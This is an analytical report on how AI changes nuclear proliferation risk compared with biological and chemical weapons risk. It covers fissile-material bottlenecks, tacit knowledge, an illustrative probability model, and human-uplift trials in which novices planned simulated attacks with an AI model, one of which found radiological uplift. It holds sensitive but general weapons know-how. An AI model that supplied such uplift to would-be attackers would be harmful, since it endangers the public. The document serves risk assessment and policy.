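# How AI Nuclear Proliferation Risk Compares with Biological and Chemical Risk

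## The three kinds of weapon and the ways AI could help make them

Governments usually group nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as weapons of mass destruction. For several years AI developers and security officials have warned that AI systems could make some of these weapons easier to build. Many analysts think AI adds more to the danger of biological weapons than to the danger of nuclear proliferation (the spread of nuclear weapons, or of the ability to make them, to states or groups that lack them). They usually rank chemical weapons between the two or level with biological weapons. The question here is whether that ranking is right and what it depends on.

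The ranking matters because safeguards can also restrict legitimate research. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design from its Fable 5 model to another model, Opus 5. The company acknowledges in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Fable 5 is therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Overestimating the biological risk would restrict scientists needlessly, while underestimating the nuclear risk would leave a real danger unwatched. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a year-long study for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, asked whether the heavy attention to biology leaves equally serious nuclear and chemical risks unexamined. Specialists have begun to consider biological and nuclear risks together. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance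 Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes a meeting of more than 100 experts in California that April on how AI may affect both.

### How the weapons do harm

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms (fission) or joining light ones (fusion). *Nuclear Weapon*, a fact sheet from the CDC, the US public health agency, says the explosion releases a blast wave, intense light, heat and radiation. The fireball vaporises everything inside it, and the resulting cloud cools into radioactive dust, called fallout, which the wind can carry for miles. The blast and burns kill or injure people near the explosion, while people downwind face radiation sickness and contaminated food and water. Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or plutonium.

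A radiological device, or "dirty bomb", uses an ordinary explosive to scatter radioactive material. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Dirty Bombs*, a nuclear bomb's explosion is millions of times more powerful. Most dirty bombs would not release enough radiation to kill anyone or cause severe illness, and the explosive would do more bodily harm than the radioactivity. The main effects would be panic, contamination and cleanup costs. The materials also differ from those in a nuclear bomb. Hospitals, research laboratories and construction sites routinely use radioactive sources, though the vast majority of these would be of no use in a dirty bomb. These differences justify the separate letters for radiological and nuclear weapons in the common abbreviation CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), and we can learn little about nuclear weapons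 from evidence about radiological ones.

Chemical weapons poison people. The OPCW, which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, defines them by purpose in *What is a Chemical Weapon?*: any toxic chemical, or ingredient for making one, counts unless its holder has it for a permitted use and in a quantity that fits that use. The main agents harm the body in different ways. Choking agents such as chlorine make the lungs fill with fluid. Blister agents such as sulfur mustard burn the skin, eyes and airways, and injure many more people than they kill. Blood agents stop cells from using oxygen. Nerve agents such as sarin and VX block an enzyme that the nervous system needs, which makes muscles and glands overactive; high doses cause seizures, paralysis and unconsciousness. None of these substances multiplies, so the amount released limits the harm.

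Biological weapons spread disease-causing organisms or toxins to harm people, animals or crops. They generally combine an agent with a means of delivering it, according to *Biological weapons* from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). IEEE's *Biological weapons* describes two differences from chemical weapons. A living agent can multiply inside its host and travel beyond the place of release, and an incubation period delays the first symptoms, so an attack may go unnoticed until patients appear. Even then, according to UNODA, investigators would find it hard to tell an attack from an accident or a natural outbreak. Only some agents pass from person to person, and the most extreme casualty estimates involve those agents. Toxins such as ricin are poisons made by living organisms. They do not reproduce, and both the chemical and the biological weapons treaties cover them.

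### The five stages of a weapons programme

Bajema and Zarka divide the work of making and using any of these weapons into five stages. The table's last column is based on their distinction between digital work, where AI is strong, and physical work, where it is much weaker.

| Stage | What the makers must do | Mainly information or physical work? |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Learn and extend the relevant science, up to pilot scale | Mainly information, until a design needs an experiment |
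| Acquisition | Obtain source materials, equipment and facilities | Mixed: identifying what to get is information, getting it is physical |
| Production | Scale up from small trials to useful quantities | Mainly physical |
| Weaponisation | Turn the material into a working weapon and test it | Mainly physical, with some digital design |
| Delivery | Bring the weapon to its target | Mixed: planning is information, the delivery system is physical |

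A programme has to complete all five stages, so even great help with one may change little if it is still stuck at another. For nuclear weapons, the main obstacle is usually getting fissile material. For biological weapons, the experts Bajema and Zarka consulted expected AI to help most at the start, with ideas, literature and protein design, and much less with keeping an organism alive and effective as a weapon. They explained that weaponising a pathogen has almost no civilian use, so there is little data on it for a model to learn from.

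The physical stages depend on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Researchers disagree about how much of it AI can supply. Many of Bajema and Zarka's experts thought that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably can't act on the answers. But the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that models can already pass on some tacit knowledge, for instance by diagnosing what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. The two positions are partly compatible, because advice on a failed experiment is most useful to someone who has a laboratory and can run the experiment again.

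### Novices, experts and two kinds of AI

Uplift is how much more a person or group can do with AI than with other available tools. If a chatbot supplies a fact that a search engine could find in a minute, the uplift is close to zero, even if the fact is alarming. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared attack plans by non-experts who had an AI model with those by non-experts who had only public tools such as internet search.

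Writers on the subject mostly have novices in mind when they speak of uplift, which increases the number of people who could attempt an attack. A person with one college biology course who can suddenly do a trained microbiologist's work has received uplift. Bajema and Zarka call it raising the ceiling when AI makes already skilled or well-funded actors more capable, and so faster or more dangerous. For example, AI might let a state laboratory finish its design work in half the time, or design something it could not have designed before. Bajema and Zarka's survey respondents leaned towards this second effect, calling AI an accelerator rather than an equaliser. Bengio and colleagues treat the matter as unsettled.

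The kind of AI also matters. General-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous quantities of text, and anyone who can type can use them. They can explain, plan, write code and, increasingly, carry out computer tasks on their own. Specialised scientific tools learn from biological or chemical data and do narrower work, such as predicting whether a molecule is toxic or designing a new protein. These tools can be dangerous if misused. Researchers have used one to design a heavily modified virus, which infects bacteria and not people. Others altered a program meant to make molecules less toxic so that it made them more toxic.

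Language models and biological tools also differ in their protections. The company that runs a language model can build in model safeguards, such as refusals and filters, that stop the model from giving dangerous help. Most biological tools are open-weight, so anyone can download, run and modify them. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 such tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. The difficulty of using the tools offers some protection, but this is weakening because language models can now operate specialised software for a user who asks in plain English. It remains unclear how much this helps a beginner, as opposed to a working scientist.

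Nuclear weapons have no close equivalent to this stock of public design tools. Advanced states can train custom models on their own classified data, but most would-be proliferators have no such data. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) grant that the market has little reason to produce a narrow nuclear-design model. They argue that this is less reassuring than it seems, because companies train general-purpose models to excel at mathematics, coding and scientific reasoning. Companies do this because those skills sell, but they are also useful for weapons work. Allison and Herzog forecast that AI could eventually replace some of the specialists a new nuclear programme would otherwise have to find. They offer no test of a model on weapons work to support this, but their argument is the most direct challenge to the idea that AI would be of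 little use to a proliferator.

### What AI models can do in late 2026

The evidence is strongest for biology. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that AI systems matched or exceeded experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The most often quoted result is for an older model, OpenAI's o3 from 2025, which outperformed 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting laboratory protocols. Later models can do more. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give operational support on others.

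Anthropic also treats several of its models, including Mythos 5.1, as able to give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds who want to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It bases its precautions on this assumption, but the assumption does not show that a novice could carry the work through to a weapon. An outside review, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, points out that the remaining question for Anthropic is whether a model can replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed them up, which the company is now testing. Scientists are also a concern. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports Anthropic's September 2026 disclosure that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development.

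There is less public evidence on nuclear weapons, partly because much of the knowledge needed for a proper test is classified. Gupta and colleagues found that a model gave expert-level instructions in all four CBRN domains, but they confirmed a material improvement in non-experts' plans only for radiological weapons. Their nuclear scenario covered obtaining material and moving it across a border, but not production.

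Hacking may be the more relevant AI skill for nuclear weapons. Herzog and colleagues recount that Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws. Anthropic later described Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as its strongest models yet in this field. Bajema and Zarka had already warned that AI-assisted hackers would have more to steal as nuclear programmes digitise their classified design information.

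### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Discussions of "AI and weapons of mass destruction" often slide between four different events.

One nuclear risk is that another state acquires nuclear weapons. Nine states have them today: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), along with India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. To become the tenth, a state would have to decide to build them and complete all the stages above. The most likely candidates are latent states, which lack nuclear weapons but have the technology to build them fairly quickly. AI would mostly help by saving time or specialist labour, or by making the work easier to hide.

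Nuclear terrorism involves a non-state actor, meaning a terrorist group, cult, criminal network or individual acting without a government. Such an actor would be unlikely to make its own fissile material. The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) draws on nuclear security experts whose two main concerns are the theft of material that could be used in a nuclear device and sabotage of a nuclear facility that causes a massive release of radiation. The Forum, an association of AI companies, worries that AI models could help attackers piece together public information about a site, plan an assault or deceive its staff. None of this requires knowledge of weapon design, and sabotage would not cause a nuclear explosion.

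A state or a non-state actor could carry out a biological or chemical attack, on a scale from a single assassination to an epidemic. Bajema and Zarka see interest shifting from battlefield use towards smaller, targeted operations. The main fear in AI policy is the opposite case, in which a small group releases something that spreads.

Existing nuclear powers could fight a nuclear war without any further proliferation. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *World nuclear forces* estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states held about 12,187 warheads at the start of 2026. About 4,012 were deployed with operational forces, and between 2,100 and 2,200 of those were on high alert. AI could affect the risk of such a war if it is used in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which leaders receive warnings and order nuclear use. Participants at a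 February 2026 roundtable, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), saw potentially extreme risks in AI that advises leaders on whether to launch, but thought AI in weapons research might carry less risk.

Mixing up these events distorts the comparison. For example, it is a mistake to compare the chance of a biological attack by a small group with the death toll of a war between the United States and Russia, because the probability comes from one event and the damage from another. Similarly, a faulty AI early-warning system is a serious nuclear danger, but it is not evidence that AI helps anyone acquire nuclear weapons. The events need separate estimates even though they affect one another, since each new nuclear state adds a party that could start a war or enter one by accident.

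### The common view

The common view focuses on who could newly get a weapon and how much AI would help them. It holds that AI mostly supplies information and that a lack of information seldom stops a nuclear programme. The Frontier Model Forum says the nuclear field has physical barriers and mature security arrangements that biosecurity and cybersecurity lack, and Bajema and Zarka expect AI to make nuclear work more efficient without making the weapons accessible. Biology looks more exposed because its equipment and methods are also used in ordinary medicine and industry, because expertise is a larger part of the difficulty of making a weapon, and because a contagious agent could spread beyond the people a group first infects. Chemical weapons also require expertise and rely on equipment and methods with commercial uses, but a poison does not spread from victim to victim.

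That judgement combines claims about six things:

- how hard it is to obtain and produce the necessary materials;
- how much help from AI researchers have actually measured;
- how many people each kind of weapon could kill;
- how easily others can discover a secret programme or identify an attacker;
- how well treaties, inspections and export controls work;
- which actors, from governments to lone individuals, gain most from AI.

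## Materials and production as the limiting step

The main argument for ranking nuclear risk lower is that a nuclear weapon requires fissile material, which an AI model cannot supply. A group that wants a biological weapon can grow a large amount of an agent from a small sample, so its harder problem is often skill, and AI might supply some of that.

### How much material a bomb needs

The usual bomb materials, highly enriched uranium and plutonium, both have to be manufactured. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form needed for weapons, so producers have to raise its share in an enrichment plant. Plutonium forms inside nuclear reactors, and a reprocessing plant then has to separate it from the highly radioactive used fuel.

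The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the system of nuclear safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Its inspectors work with a unit called the significant quantity. In its 2022 safeguards glossary, the IAEA defines this as roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses along the way. One significant quantity is:

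- 8 kg of plutonium;
- 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, meaning uranium with a uranium-235 share of at least 20%;
- 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium, or about 10 tonnes of natural uranium, either of which would need further enrichment.

*The IAEA's “Significant Quantity”* (Moore, 2025) explains that the agency uses these figures to decide how often to inspect. People often mistake them for the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy makes different assumptions about the adversary and uses 4 kg for plutonium. Moore warns that the system may have a gap if a country can divert enough material for a weapon without reaching the IAEA's threshold. But producing even 4 kg of plutonium takes a reactor and a reprocessing plant.

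The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn diverted material into metal bomb parts. It would need 7 to 10 days if it started with plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three months with used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months with low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume that the state has already built its facilities, tested its processes and assembled the weapon's other parts, so the remaining time depends mostly on the form of its material.

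### What the first bombs cost

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, shows how much of the work lies in production. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the programme's cost through the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion, or about $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, took 63% of the money, and Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium, took 21%. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, took 4%.

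Production's share of the cost depends a little on what is counted. The enrichment plants and Hanford come to 74%, excluding Oak Ridge's research laboratory, headquarters and utilities. The full cost of both sites, plus the project's raw materials and heavy water, comes to 90%. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, concludes that the bomb was arguably more an industrial project than a scientific one, and explains Nazi Germany's failure in the same way. Germany's scientists were not too far behind in their understanding, but the country never came close to industrial production.

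Spending is only a rough guide to difficulty, though. The Americans inflated the production bill by paying for several enrichment methods at once, and they underestimated the design work. Mackenzie and Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised a colleague against joining Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy, but the laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff.

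The Soviet programme is a better test of how much knowledge alone helps. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, about as much design help as any proliferator could hope for. The Soviet Union had excellent physicists, and Stalin gave the work top priority, yet copying the bomb took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Dennis points out in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in a CIA journal, that the Soviets still had to create an entire nuclear industry. They also had to work out for themselves many practical skills that the documents did not convey.

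Later programmes ran into the same obstacle. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1993 study for the US Congress, called obtaining nuclear material the "greatest single obstacle" for most countries. Iraq had spent many billions of dollars on several enrichment methods, but according to Mackenzie and Spinardi it had not produced enough material for one bomb by its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The Office's advice on export controls is also relevant to AI. It saw little value in restricting supercomputers compared with restricting the technology for producing nuclear material, because designing a first-generation bomb did not require one.

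The Office noted that if weapon-grade material leaked from the former Soviet Union, a buyer could skip producing it, the hardest and most expensive step. It had found no reliable evidence that anyone had smuggled out a militarily significant quantity.

### Living agents and chemical precursors

The same 1993 study compared all three kinds of weapon. The table gives its main estimates, which concern states that want a military arsenal.

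| | Nuclear | Biological | Chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting material | Uranium ore is common; weapon-grade material is extremely hard to obtain | A small culture, which multiplies | Precursor chemicals, many of them common in industry and some hard to buy |
| Amount that matters militarily | Kilograms per bomb | As little as a few kilograms | Hundreds of tons |
| Cost in 1993 | About $200 million for the cheapest open route to one bomb a year; 10 to 50 times that for a larger secret programme | Possibly under $10 million for a large arsenal | Tens of millions of dollars |
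| Main difficulty | Producing fissile material | Keeping the agent potent in storage and delivery | Some difficult production steps, then building effective munitions |

A nuclear weapon also requires a minimum amount of material, unlike chemical and biological weapons. A group with half the fissile material needed for a chain reaction cannot produce a nuclear explosion, while a group with half the chemical agent it intended to make still has a weapon. The starting amount matters least for a living agent, because the producer can grow more within days or weeks.

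Materials are a bigger obstacle for chemical weapons than for biological ones, but a smaller obstacle than for nuclear ones. An army needs precursors by the ton, and large purchases are easier to restrict than small ones. A group planning to attack a single building would need far less, so the difficulty of getting materials protects better against chemical warfare than against chemical terrorism.

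The study's most relevant remark for AI may be that the biotechnology industry is "information-intensive rather than capital-intensive", because a better source of information should help most in such an industry. But the study also judged that the basic techniques for producing known biological agents were not difficult for a country with a modest pharmaceutical industry, and that trained staff were widely available. Skill was not very scarce for such a state in 1993, so the claim that skill limits biological weapons applies best to groups without trained people.

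### A simple model of the stages

A short formula makes the argument easier to test:

success = p(knowledge) × p(materials) × p(other stages)

Here p(knowledge) is the probability that a group knows how to do the work, p(materials) is the probability that it gets the materials it needs, and p(other stages) is the probability that it completes the remaining stages. Because the chance of success is the product of these terms, it is low if any of them is very low.

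The following numbers are invented and only illustrate the arithmetic. They set p(other stages) to 1 for both weapons.

| | p(materials) | p(knowledge) without AI | p(knowledge) with AI | Success without AI | Success with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 | 0.0003 |
| Biological | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

AI adds about 130 times as much to the chance of biological success as to the chance of nuclear success, even though it increases nuclear knowledge more in absolute terms (0.3, against 0.08 for biological knowledge).

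Under the formula, knowledge matters even where materials are scarce, because doubling it doubles the chance of success for either weapon. If biological knowledge had only doubled, from 0.02 to 0.04, the chance of success would have risen from 0.01 to 0.02. That gain would still be about 33 times the nuclear gain, because the biological chance of success starts higher. AI therefore does increase nuclear risk, but the increase is small even if the risk doubles.

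The argument also depends on how much knowledge can still improve. In the example, perfect knowledge would multiply nuclear success by a little over three, to a ceiling of 0.001, but could multiply biological success by fifty, to 0.5. Some evidence suggests that nuclear knowledge does start fairly high. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes the Nth Country Experiment, in which an American weapons laboratory in the 1960s asked three young physicists, all new to the subject, to design a credible weapon from unclassified sources. They succeeded without any AI, but they did not have to obtain fissile material or build anything, so the experiment tested only part of the formula's first term.

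The invented figure of 0.001 for nuclear materials suits a terrorist group or a country with no nuclear industry, but it is too low for a latent state that has an enrichment plant. If p(materials) were 0.5 for such a state, the same rise in knowledge from 0.3 to 0.6 would add 0.15 to its chance of success, more than the biological gain in the table. A country that can enrich uranium probably has many capable nuclear engineers already, which leaves AI less to add. Even so, the bottleneck argument is much weaker for latent states than for everyone else.

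### Can AI help anyone get nuclear material?

The formula also shows that AI could do the most nuclear harm by making materials easier to obtain. If it raised p(materials) from 0.001 to 0.003 and left knowledge at 0.3, it would add 0.0006, twice as much as doubling knowledge would. The bottleneck argument therefore depends on two premises, that knowledge is not the main obstacle and that AI has little effect on access to material.

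The AI industry's fullest statement on this point is the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (January 2026), which draws on workshops held in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. The Forum concluded that a malicious actor's main obstacle is getting high-quality nuclear material, not hazardous knowledge. It added that knowledge that is dangerous in itself is easier to identify in biology and chemistry. It suggested that testing and strengthening the protection of sites may be a better response to the nuclear threat than concentrating on what AI models can do.

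That finding is limited because the workshops covered only theft and sabotage and deliberately left out weapons development. The Forum also calls its findings preliminary, and as an industry body it has an interest in solutions that don't restrict its members' models. Still, the Office of Technology Assessment reached the same view of materials three decades earlier, when no such interest existed.

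The Frontier Model Forum's account of nuclear security gives one reason to worry that AI could make nuclear materials easier to obtain. Nuclear sites rely on several independent layers of protection, with the strongest around the most sensitive material. An AI model cannot remove a barrier or a guard, but the protection also depends partly on attackers not knowing how a site works, and a model could undermine this by piecing together public information. The Forum therefore describes AI as a possible accelerant for existing threats. How much AI could accelerate them is unclear, and outsiders may not find out soon. According to its *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, the Forum releases material on this subject only after careful expert review, because publishing could itself help attackers.

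Unlike a terrorist group, a state is likely to produce its own fissile material, and Allison and Herzog argue that AI could help with that too. They agree that undetected proliferation has been unlikely because fissile material is hard to acquire and large nuclear plants are hard to hide. But they think that language models may come to guide engineering decisions in producing the material, and that 3D printing could help further.

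Allison and Herzog also respond to Montgomery, a sceptic who argued in 2025 that states may struggle to bring new technologies into their nuclear programmes. Earlier technologies spread slowly because they were complex, required tacit knowledge and ran into weak institutions. Allison and Herzog reply that AI is different because it is already in general use, so most states will have people who are good with it. They compare this with Ukraine, where drone-racing hobbyists became the core of the country's military drone operations. The comparison is only partly convincing, because Ukraine's hobbyists already knew how to fly drones, while being good with chatbots does not mean knowing how to run an enrichment plant.

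Knowledge and materials overlap in biology as well. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which presents a set of test questions on hazardous knowledge, argues that some kinds of knowledge make supplies easier to get. This is its response to critics who say that equipment and supplies are the real bottleneck. The terms of the formula are therefore not fully independent for either weapon, and treating them as independent probably understates what AI can do.

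### Tacit knowledge and whether AI can pass it on

Much of the knowledge a group needs is tacit. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Spinardi and MacKenzie, who define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Most of the current dispute is about whether it can be written down. If it can, and people simply haven't done so yet, a well-trained AI model might do it for them, but a model that works through language cannot pass on knowledge that nobody can write down.

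Building nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge more than the Nth Country Experiment suggests. Dennis reports that American laboratories need roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable weapons designer, and that the country had only about 50 such designers at the height of the Cold War. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory in 1952, its staff had access to all the written knowledge from Los Alamos, but their first two tests failed, partly because they were trying novel designs.

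If the news reports that Dennis cites are right, Pakistan's case shows that a state can have both the plans and the material for a bomb and still lack the skill to build one. According to them, China gave Pakistan bomb blueprints in 1982, together with enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs. The gift seems to have done little to speed up Pakistan's programme, whose staff still had to learn how to build a weapon.

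Dennis calls a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower", not a show stopper. A programme without it fails more often, costs more and takes longer, but a determined state eventually succeeds. Mackenzie and Spinardi argue that the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons if the last experienced designers died without training successors. Yet they concede that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly. The need for tacit knowledge therefore protects better against a sophisticated arsenal than against a single crude bomb, for which fissile material is again the main barrier.

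In biology the skills are more often manual. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* compares laboratory work to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and then failing repeatedly. Biological material is fragile, and a stray microbe can multiply and ruin a culture, so a beginner may fail without learning why. Olvera points to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose anthrax attack harmed no one despite the cult's wealth and specialists. A commenter on the essay, who reported having worked with DNA, said it exaggerates slightly because ordinary student training covers most of the handling.

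The strongest historical evidence comes from the Soviet biological programme. Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes how a Russian institute handed over its anthrax weapon to a production plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The plant received samples and extensive written instructions but took five years to achieve production. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until scientists from the original institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site then took three more years of experiments, and the final product differed from the original.

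Ouagrham-Gormley argues from such cases that some tacit knowledge belongs to individuals, who may not know they have it, some exists only in a team and disappears when the team breaks up, and some lies in how an organisation works. An AI model that gives laboratory tips can supply only a small part of this knowledge, and a beginner can't tell when its advice is wrong. However, the staff at Stepnogorsk, a large factory, were trying to reproduce a military weapon. A small group that wanted to cause harm on a smaller scale might not need to meet the same standard.

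Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, take the opposite view. They think safety assessments give too much weight to tacit knowledge and that people can put the key elements of success into words. One of their examples is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. They also questioned three AI models from 2024 and found that all three gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus, which they treat as a test case for other viruses. This shows that models can supply good instructions, but not that a beginner could follow them, which is the point in dispute.

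Attempts to test models for tacit knowledge run into the same problem. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a multiple-choice test with questions that only someone who had tried a procedure should be able to answer. All the models tested scored above 63%, the score of a strong PhD-level expert, but none beat the 80% that experts reached by consensus. High scores on such a test can show that models have absorbed much of what experts rarely publish. But every question has a written answer, so the test cannot measure knowledge that experts are unable to write down.

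Trials with real people should be more informative, but the early results are mixed. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) concludes from computer-based work that models may be lowering the barrier posed by tacit knowledge, whereas laboratory novices in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The two results are consistent if models teach the part of laboratory skill that people can put into words and videos teach more of the rest. That difference may not last, since Bengio and colleagues note that models can now give real-time advice through video and audio.

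Equipment can also replace tacit knowledge. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a standard method for copying DNA. At first, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work. Later, anyone with basic training could buy a machine that did it. Olvera expects automated laboratories to do the same for other techniques. For now, experts have to calibrate these laboratories for each new task, so a beginner can do little with them.

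Nuclear and biological weapons both require tacit knowledge, and AI may lower that barrier for both. Even with perfect skill, a group would still need fissile material to build a nuclear weapon, but it would be much closer to producing a biological one.

### Biology's physical barriers

Critics of the bottleneck argument object that it makes biology sound like a purely intellectual exercise. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts still see equipment, regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures as significant obstacles for novices. Ouagrham-Gormley adds that contamination can ruin the work at any stage between obtaining an agent and finishing a weapon. Both the American and the Soviet programmes sometimes had contamination problems they could not solve.

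Export controls can also slow a secret programme by forcing it to buy from many sources. The parts may not fit together, and staff then have to do extra research that exposes the gaps in their knowledge. On this view, physical barriers and a lack of skill make each other harder to overcome, and an assessment that looks only at the design of an agent overstates the threat.

*The WMDP Benchmark* argues that these barriers may not last, because laboratory automation, outsourcing and amateur biology are making equipment and services easier to obtain. Governments also can't lock this equipment away as they do plutonium, because it has so many ordinary uses. Olvera answers that outsourcing one part of the work leaves the rest, including steps that no legitimate laboratory would perform.

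The objection is a good reason to doubt the invented figures in the table, where biological materials had a probability of 0.5 and the other stages were certain to succeed. Lowering the materials figure to 0.05 would cut the biological gain from 0.04 to 0.004, still about 13 times the nuclear gain. The two gains would be equal only if a biological group's combined chance of getting its materials and completing the other stages fell to about 1 in 270, while the nuclear group's other stages remained certain to succeed. Odds that poor are quite believable for a lone beginner but less so for a trained team with a working laboratory, though such a team also has less to learn from AI.

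## What experiments and expert surveys have found about AI assistance

The previous section used invented figures for how much AI adds to a group's knowledge. Researchers have tried to measure this, but they have run far more trials on biology than on chemistry and have published very little on nuclear weapons. The most direct comparison is an experiment that tested all four CBRN domains with the same method, and its results do not match the usual ranking.

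### One experiment on four kinds of weapon

In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues from Amazon and the research firm Nemesys Insights published a study in which people with little relevant training planned imaginary attacks. Participants in the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios had taken at least one college course in a related subject but had not finished a degree in it. The nuclear scenario required no coursework, because introductory courses teach little about weapons design or smuggling.

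The researchers divided the participants into three groups. The treatment group planned with an unreleased AI model from the start, while the control group had only ordinary internet search. The crossover group spent a day planning with internet search, then revised the same plans with the model on a second day.

This design separates two kinds of help. Generative uplift is the improvement from writing a plan from scratch with the model, so the researchers compared the treatment group's plans with all the plans that people had written without AI. Revisionist uplift is the improvement from using the model to revise an existing plan, so they compared the crossover group's plans before and after revision. The revisionist figure probably overstates the model's contribution, because the crossover group also had four more hours to work and no group revised its plans without AI.

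The organisers sent every plan to outside graders, 67 in all, who did not know whether AI had helped. Some were scientists in the relevant field, and others were experts on terrorism or organised crime. They rated the accuracy and completeness of each step and the chance that the whole plan would work. The researchers counted an improvement as material uplift only if it passed a strict statistical test, amounted to at least a tenth of the rating scale and appeared in both the generative and the revisionist comparisons.

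| | Participants | Material uplift | AI-assisted plans with expert-level instruction | Rated chance of delivery (bar) | Rated chance of 100 or more casualties (bar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 137 | No | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | 139 | No | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | 120 | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | 135 | No | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not rated |

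The group sizes add up to 531, though the paper gives the total as 527. The last two columns cover only plans made with AI, and the thresholds in brackets come from past cases. For example, 214 of 387 known chemical plots led to the use of a chemical agent, so a chemical plan had to reach 55%.

Only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the study's thresholds. As explained earlier, evidence about radiological weapons is weak evidence about nuclear ones.

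Biology showed the least uplift of the four, which fits poorly with the common view. The scenario may partly explain this. It featured a lone attacker with $7,500 and very little training, who would struggle to grow and spread an organism even with good advice. The result is evidence that the model did little to help such a person plan, but it doesn't show how much the model would help a trained team.

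The study found "no material uplift", but it could easily have missed a moderate improvement because each group had about 45 people per domain and the statistical test was strict. In the chemical domain, the model's help with revising the non-scientific parts of plans came close to the threshold.

The bars are less useful for comparing domains. Only 3 of 42 past radiological plots led to the use of a weapon, so a radiological plan needed a rating of 7% to pass. The chemical plans, rated at 11%, would have passed that bar but fell short of the chemical one. This doesn't affect the finding of material uplift, which is based on comparisons between groups.

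### What the nuclear scenario left out

The nuclear participants played a black-market smuggler with $75,000 who wanted to obtain enough fissile material for one weapon and take it across a border. The plan ended before production or weapon design, so the graders did not estimate casualties. The study therefore supports only the narrow claim that this model did not materially improve non-experts' plans for smuggling nuclear material.

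The previous section argued that AI could do the most nuclear harm by making material easier to get, and there is some evidence that one model offered little help with that. The graders gave the AI-assisted plans an 8% chance of success, below the 17% that Gupta and colleagues derived from 23 known thefts, in 19 of which the material was recovered. Thefts that nobody noticed aren't counted, so the true success rate could be higher.

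The researchers treated the nuclear question as open and gave medium priority to finding out why the model had helped users produce expert-level plans in a calibration test.

### What specialists expect

The Vienna Center study by Bajema and Zarka covers the stages that the smuggling scenario left out, but it is based on expert opinion rather than tests. The team reviewed the literature, conducted interviews, and then sent specialists a survey of about 150 questions. Finally, it held a workshop where experts from government, universities and industry worked through scenarios for the next five to ten years. Most core survey questions received 20 to 42 answers on nuclear weapons, 29 to 53 on biological weapons and 17 to 34 on chemical weapons. Most respondents came from the United States and allied countries.

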